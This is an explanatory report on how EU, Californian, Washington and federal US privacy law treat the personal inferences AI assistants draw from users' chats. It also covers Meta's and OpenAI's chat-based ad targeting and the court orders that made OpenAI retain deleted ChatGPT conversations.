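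The package would also relax Article 9 for AI. Training data often contains health information that a developer did not want and can't easily find. The proposed exemption would cover this information if the developer had tried to avoid and remove it. In the June draft, the Council of the EU excluded from the exemption sensitive data "directly acquired by or provided to" an AI system in use, as well as cases in which a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. If the final law keeps these limits, the exemption will not cover a health note that an assistant writes from a user's messages and uses to personalize its answers. The provider would still need explicit consent or another existing exception.

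The Commission had also proposed rewriting Article 22 on automated decisions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft from early 2026 that appeared to drop those changes. Parliament could raise the matter again.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their uses and risks. It applies alongside the GDPR, so a company that complies with one can still break the other.

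Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face. The words of a typed message are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover an assistant that infers a user's religion from requests for recipes.

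Signals other than text could count as biometric data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on a related ban, which covers emotion recognition at work and in schools, inferring emotions from text alone falls outside the ban, but inferring them from keystroke patterns can fall within it. An assistant that infers a user's ethnic origin from their voice would therefore raise questions that a text assistant does not. Inferring that a user has diabetes would fall outside the ban on biometric categorization in any case, because health is not among the characteristics it lists.

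The Act also prohibits some harmful uses of a profile, whatever kind of data it comes from. An AI system may not exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant could break this rule if it inferred that a user was deeply in debt and steered them toward a ruinous loan, but not if it remembered the debt to suggest cheaper meals.

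Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to select job applicants, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Systems with these uses always count as high-risk if they profile people. A general assistant that suggests breakfasts is not high-risk merely because it has a memory.

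Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. A rejected job applicant could use it if a manager had relied on an AI system's assessment. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. KIberblick reports that this part has been in force since July.

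## Advertising, court demands and American privacy law

Meta and OpenAI use chats to choose advertisements, and an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. What Americans can do about such uses of their chats depends largely on the state they live in.

### How Meta uses chats to choose ads

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking. Meta may conclude that this person likes hiking and show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. It uses both spoken and typed chats. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would not use chats from before the starting date.

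The change does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said in 2025 that it hoped to offer it everywhere soon, but all three were still excluded on 6 December 2026, according to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*

Elsewhere, people who use Meta AI can't opt out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta to Use AI Chats to Personalize Content, Ads From December*. They can adjust the ads they see in their settings, and they can keep WhatsApp chats from affecting their other accounts by leaving WhatsApp out of the Accounts Center, which links a person's Meta accounts. Under the revised Facebook policy, Meta also collects what other people tell its AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, so avoiding the assistant doesn't keep a person out of its records entirely.

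Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership to show ads. This protection depends on how Meta decides what a conversation is about. A request for low-sugar breakfasts is about cooking, although it may suggest diabetes. Debt is not on the list, so a question about overdue rent could lead to ads for credit.

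Meta defends its use of chats by arguing that they are no different from other activity on its platforms. Its privacy policy manager, Christy Harris, called them "another piece of the input" in The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). Meta compares a chat about hiking to posting a video about hiking or liking a hiking page, and says many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant.

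The comparison with a posted video is weak because people post videos for others to see, whereas they ask an assistant questions to get answers. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT users were much less comfortable with advertisers using inferences than with the platform doing so.

Meta has since tried to reassure users by making privacy central to the September launch of its assistant Muse. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) describes this as a major shift for a company built on customer data. Meta still has a strong reason to use what it learns, because advertising accounted for 98% of its projected 2025 revenue, according to Fortune.

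### How ChatGPT chooses ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Over the next six months it extended them to eight more countries, including the United Kingdom and Brazil. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more in Europe. According to Zoltan, the ads have been available in 89 countries since 21 October. Only adults on the Free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, see the ads, which usually appear in a labelled box below an answer.

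Advertisers supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product may be relevant. These hints guide the matching but are not strict rules, according to OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's software compares the hints, the ad and the advertiser's web page with the user's current conversation, then ranks the suitable ads partly by relevance and partly by each advertiser's bid. In an example from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone researching recipes sees an ad for a meal kit.

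If ad personalization is on, the software can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. A user who asks for a weekend recipe might then see a vegetarian meal kit because of a lentil curry they asked about months earlier. Personalization is on by default where OpenAI offers it, according to Zoltan, but users have several ways to limit it:

| What the user does | Effect |
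|---|---|
| Turns off "Past chats and memory" | Ads rely more on the current chat and no longer use older chats or memory |
| Turns off ad personalization | Ads use the current chat and basic context such as general location and language |
| Starts a temporary chat | No ads in that chat |
| Chooses the ad-free option on the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and no access to some tools |
| Pays for Plus or Pro | No ads |

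Personalized ads are not yet available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, but OpenAI's European privacy policy already provides for them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that the policy relies on consent for personalized ads, including those that use past chats, and on legitimate interests for ads based on the current chat. OpenAI plans to ask users to opt in before personalized ads begin, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

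OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads can't appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This rule limits where an ad appears, but doesn't limit the information used to choose it. OpenAI also promises not to give advertisers sensitive information, but it does not promise there that its own system will ignore a user's remembered illness when choosing an ad to show beside a recipe.

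The rule against showing ads to children depends on attribute inference. To estimate a user's age, OpenAI's software considers the age they state, when they use ChatGPT, how long they have had the account and what they discuss. The software may make mistakes, since age was the hardest of three attributes to infer for the model tested in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, though that test covered only adults.

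### Selling data and selling an audience

OpenAI says it never sells user data to advertisers. Selling data would mean giving the buyer a copy, such as a list of people who probably have diabetes, which the buyer could keep, combine with other records or pass on. A company can instead charge advertisers to show ads to the kinds of people they describe, without revealing who those people are. ChatGPT advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, along with any messages users choose to send them. Under Meta's privacy policy, advertisers receive reports on how many people and what kinds of people saw an ad, without details that identify them.

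Selling access exposes users to far fewer companies than selling data does. But the provider still makes the inferences, and it has a financial reason to make more of them.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that advertisers can also upload lists of their customers' email addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at the matching ChatGPT users. Advertisers can't see who matched, and the audience must include at least 25,000 users. Without a minimum, an advertiser could upload one person's address, aim an ad at conversations about divorce, and learn from a single view of the ad that the person had discussed it.

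Even so, a click can reveal something about the person who made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users have diabetes, and that an ad for sugar-free sweets reaches 30% of them and 3% of everyone else. If both groups are equally likely to click, the chance that someone who clicks has diabetes is:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 0.53

The advertiser could therefore guess that about half of these visitors have diabetes, and would learn the names of those who placed an order. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, forbid advertisers to identify ChatGPT users, or to infer sensitive information about anyone from the audience tools or related reports. They also ban uploading data about health, religion, financial distress and other sensitive matters. But OpenAI would have difficulty detecting a violation, because an advertiser can make the inference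 on its own computers.

Advertisers also send information to OpenAI when they place its tracking code on their websites to measure whether ads lead to sales. Zoltan reports that when the website PrivacyAffairs tested American telehealth sites, the code sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. A user who never mentions a condition in a chat could therefore still reveal it to OpenAI by visiting another company's site.

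OpenAI also advertises its own products elsewhere. To do so, it gives social networks and advertising companies identifiers, such as cookie numbers and scrambled email addresses, and basic facts, such as whether someone signed up for the free plan. It doesn't give them conversations. Some state laws classify giving out this data as targeted advertising or "sharing", and users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy" in their settings.

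### The case for ads

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026), OpenAI reported over a billion weekly users and ad sales running at $1 billion a year. It argues that ads can help people who are already comparing products, and says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says its measures of user trust have held up, but doesn't give the figures.

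The need to fund free access, which matters most to people who can't afford a subscription, is a better argument for ads in general than for using people's past chats to personalize them. In much of Europe, OpenAI already sells ads based on the current chat alone. To justify using past chats, it would need to show how much extra money personalization brings in and what users get in return.

Microsoft Copilot shows ads and can use chat history and memory to personalize them, while Claude and the Gemini app had no ads as of 6 December, according to Zoltan. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads. Google has not made such a pledge for Gemini and recently advertised a job for someone to add ads to it.

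### When deleted chats had to stay

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. A federal court in New York later combined the case with similar suits from other publishers and authors. The news publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI said the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts.

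OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Wang also rejected a ChatGPT user's request to join the case. The user had called the order a mass surveillance program.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. For example, someone who deleted a chat about an illness in June 2025 could no longer see it, but OpenAI still had a copy months after it would normally have erased it.

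### Twenty million conversations

The parties then disagreed about which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for a much larger number, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the publishers' claims.

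In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying information, and in December she declined to reconsider. She found that conversations without copied articles were also relevant because they could help OpenAI argue fair use. She also found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the logs gave users enough protection.

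Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI. Users did volunteer the messages, but her reasoning is less convincing for what someone could infer from them, since most users can't predict those inferences.

Removing names does not remove the cues in the rest of the text, though sampling does reduce the risk. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 20 billion, each had a one in a thousand chance of selection. A heavy user with 461 conversations, the average in the study by Karnam and colleagues, would then expect to have about half a conversation in the sample:

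461 × (20 million / 20 billion) ≈ 0.46

The lawyers would therefore rarely have had enough conversations from one person to combine weak cues, as someone with access to that person's full history could. But a single conversation could identify its writer if it contained a résumé or described an unusual dispute at work.

### What California counts as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to companies above a certain size that do business in the state. As Loomba and Leong point out, it explicitly counts inferences as personal information when they are used to build a profile of a consumer, such as one reflecting the person's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. An assistant's note that a user probably has diabetes is therefore personal information if it is used to build a profile, and so is a note that the user likes short answers.

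Companies could still argue that users had a right to see only what the company had collected, and that it had created the inferences itself. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, rejected this argument in Opinion No. 20-303 (2022). He concluded that people have a right to know the inferences a company has generated about them internally, unless the company can show that an exception applies. For this right to apply, the inference must meet two conditions:

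1. The company drew it from information of the kinds listed in the law, such as purchases, location or online activity. The information may come from the consumer, from another company or from public records.
2. The company uses it to create a profile of the consumer.

The second condition excludes some temporary inferences. In Bonta's example, a company works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a package and does not use it for a profile. If an assistant guesses that a user has an illness while answering one question, and saves nothing, that guess might fall outside the right for the same reason.

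Companies don't have to reveal the algorithms behind their inferences if the algorithms are trade secrets. But a company that withholds an inference as a trade secret has to justify that claim. The opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give such opinions considerable weight.

Californians can also ask a company to correct inaccurate personal information. Their right to deletion is narrower, because the CCPA limits it to information the company collected "from" the consumer. A user can have messages deleted, but the company could argue that it may keep any conclusions it drew from those messages. Users can limit the use of sensitive information, including health data, but only if the company collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them.

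The law gives people less control over ads. They can opt out of a company selling their information or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different businesses. Probably neither opt-out applies when OpenAI uses a person's chats to choose the ads they see in ChatGPT, because no other company receives the chats.

### Automated decisions in California

California's privacy agency has also written rules on automated decisions. They cover technology that fully or substantially replaces people in making significant decisions about loans, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements.

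Before using such technology, a company must tell people what it is for and how it works. It must usually let them opt out, though it can sometimes instead offer an appeal to a human who can change the decision. If a person asks, it must also explain how the technology produced a decision about them. If a lender's software rejected an applicant because of an illness inferred from chats, the applicant could ask how the software had used that information.

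An earlier draft also covered profiling for behavioural advertising, but the agency dropped this, and the final rules state that advertising is not a significant decision. The final list also omits insurance, where an inferred illness could do particular harm. Ordinary personalized answers are not covered either, but a company that processes sensitive personal information must generally assess the risks, even if it makes no significant decisions.

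### Washington State and the federal government

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) deals more directly with inferred illnesses. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from other data, for instance through machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary to provide something the consumer requested. To sell the data, the company needs a separate signed authorization. Consumers can sue over violations.

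Federal privacy law has more gaps. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to what someone tells a general-purpose AI assistant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. If OpenAI gave advertisers the chats it has promised to keep from them, the FTC could treat that as deception.

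Two FTC cases show how American privacy law can apply to health information and profiles. In 2023, the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of giving customers' health information to Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private. In a case settled in January 2025, the FTC accused Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, such as medical decisions and religious views, that it had inferred from people's locations. The second case is closer to an assistant's memory because people had not disclosed those facts. But Gravy Analytics sold its inferences to others, so the case gives little indication of how the law would apply to a provider that uses them only within its own service.

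In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### One inferred illness under different laws

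The EU, California and Washington would give different protection to the user whose questions on her father's behalf led an assistant to note that she "probably has diabetes". The note can count as protected information in all three places, even though she never said she was ill. In the EU, the provider would normally need her explicit consent before storing the note, and she could demand its deletion if it had no such consent. Washington would require her consent unless the provider needed the note for something she had requested. In California, the provider could usually store the note without asking, and she would have to find it, correct it or limit its use herself.
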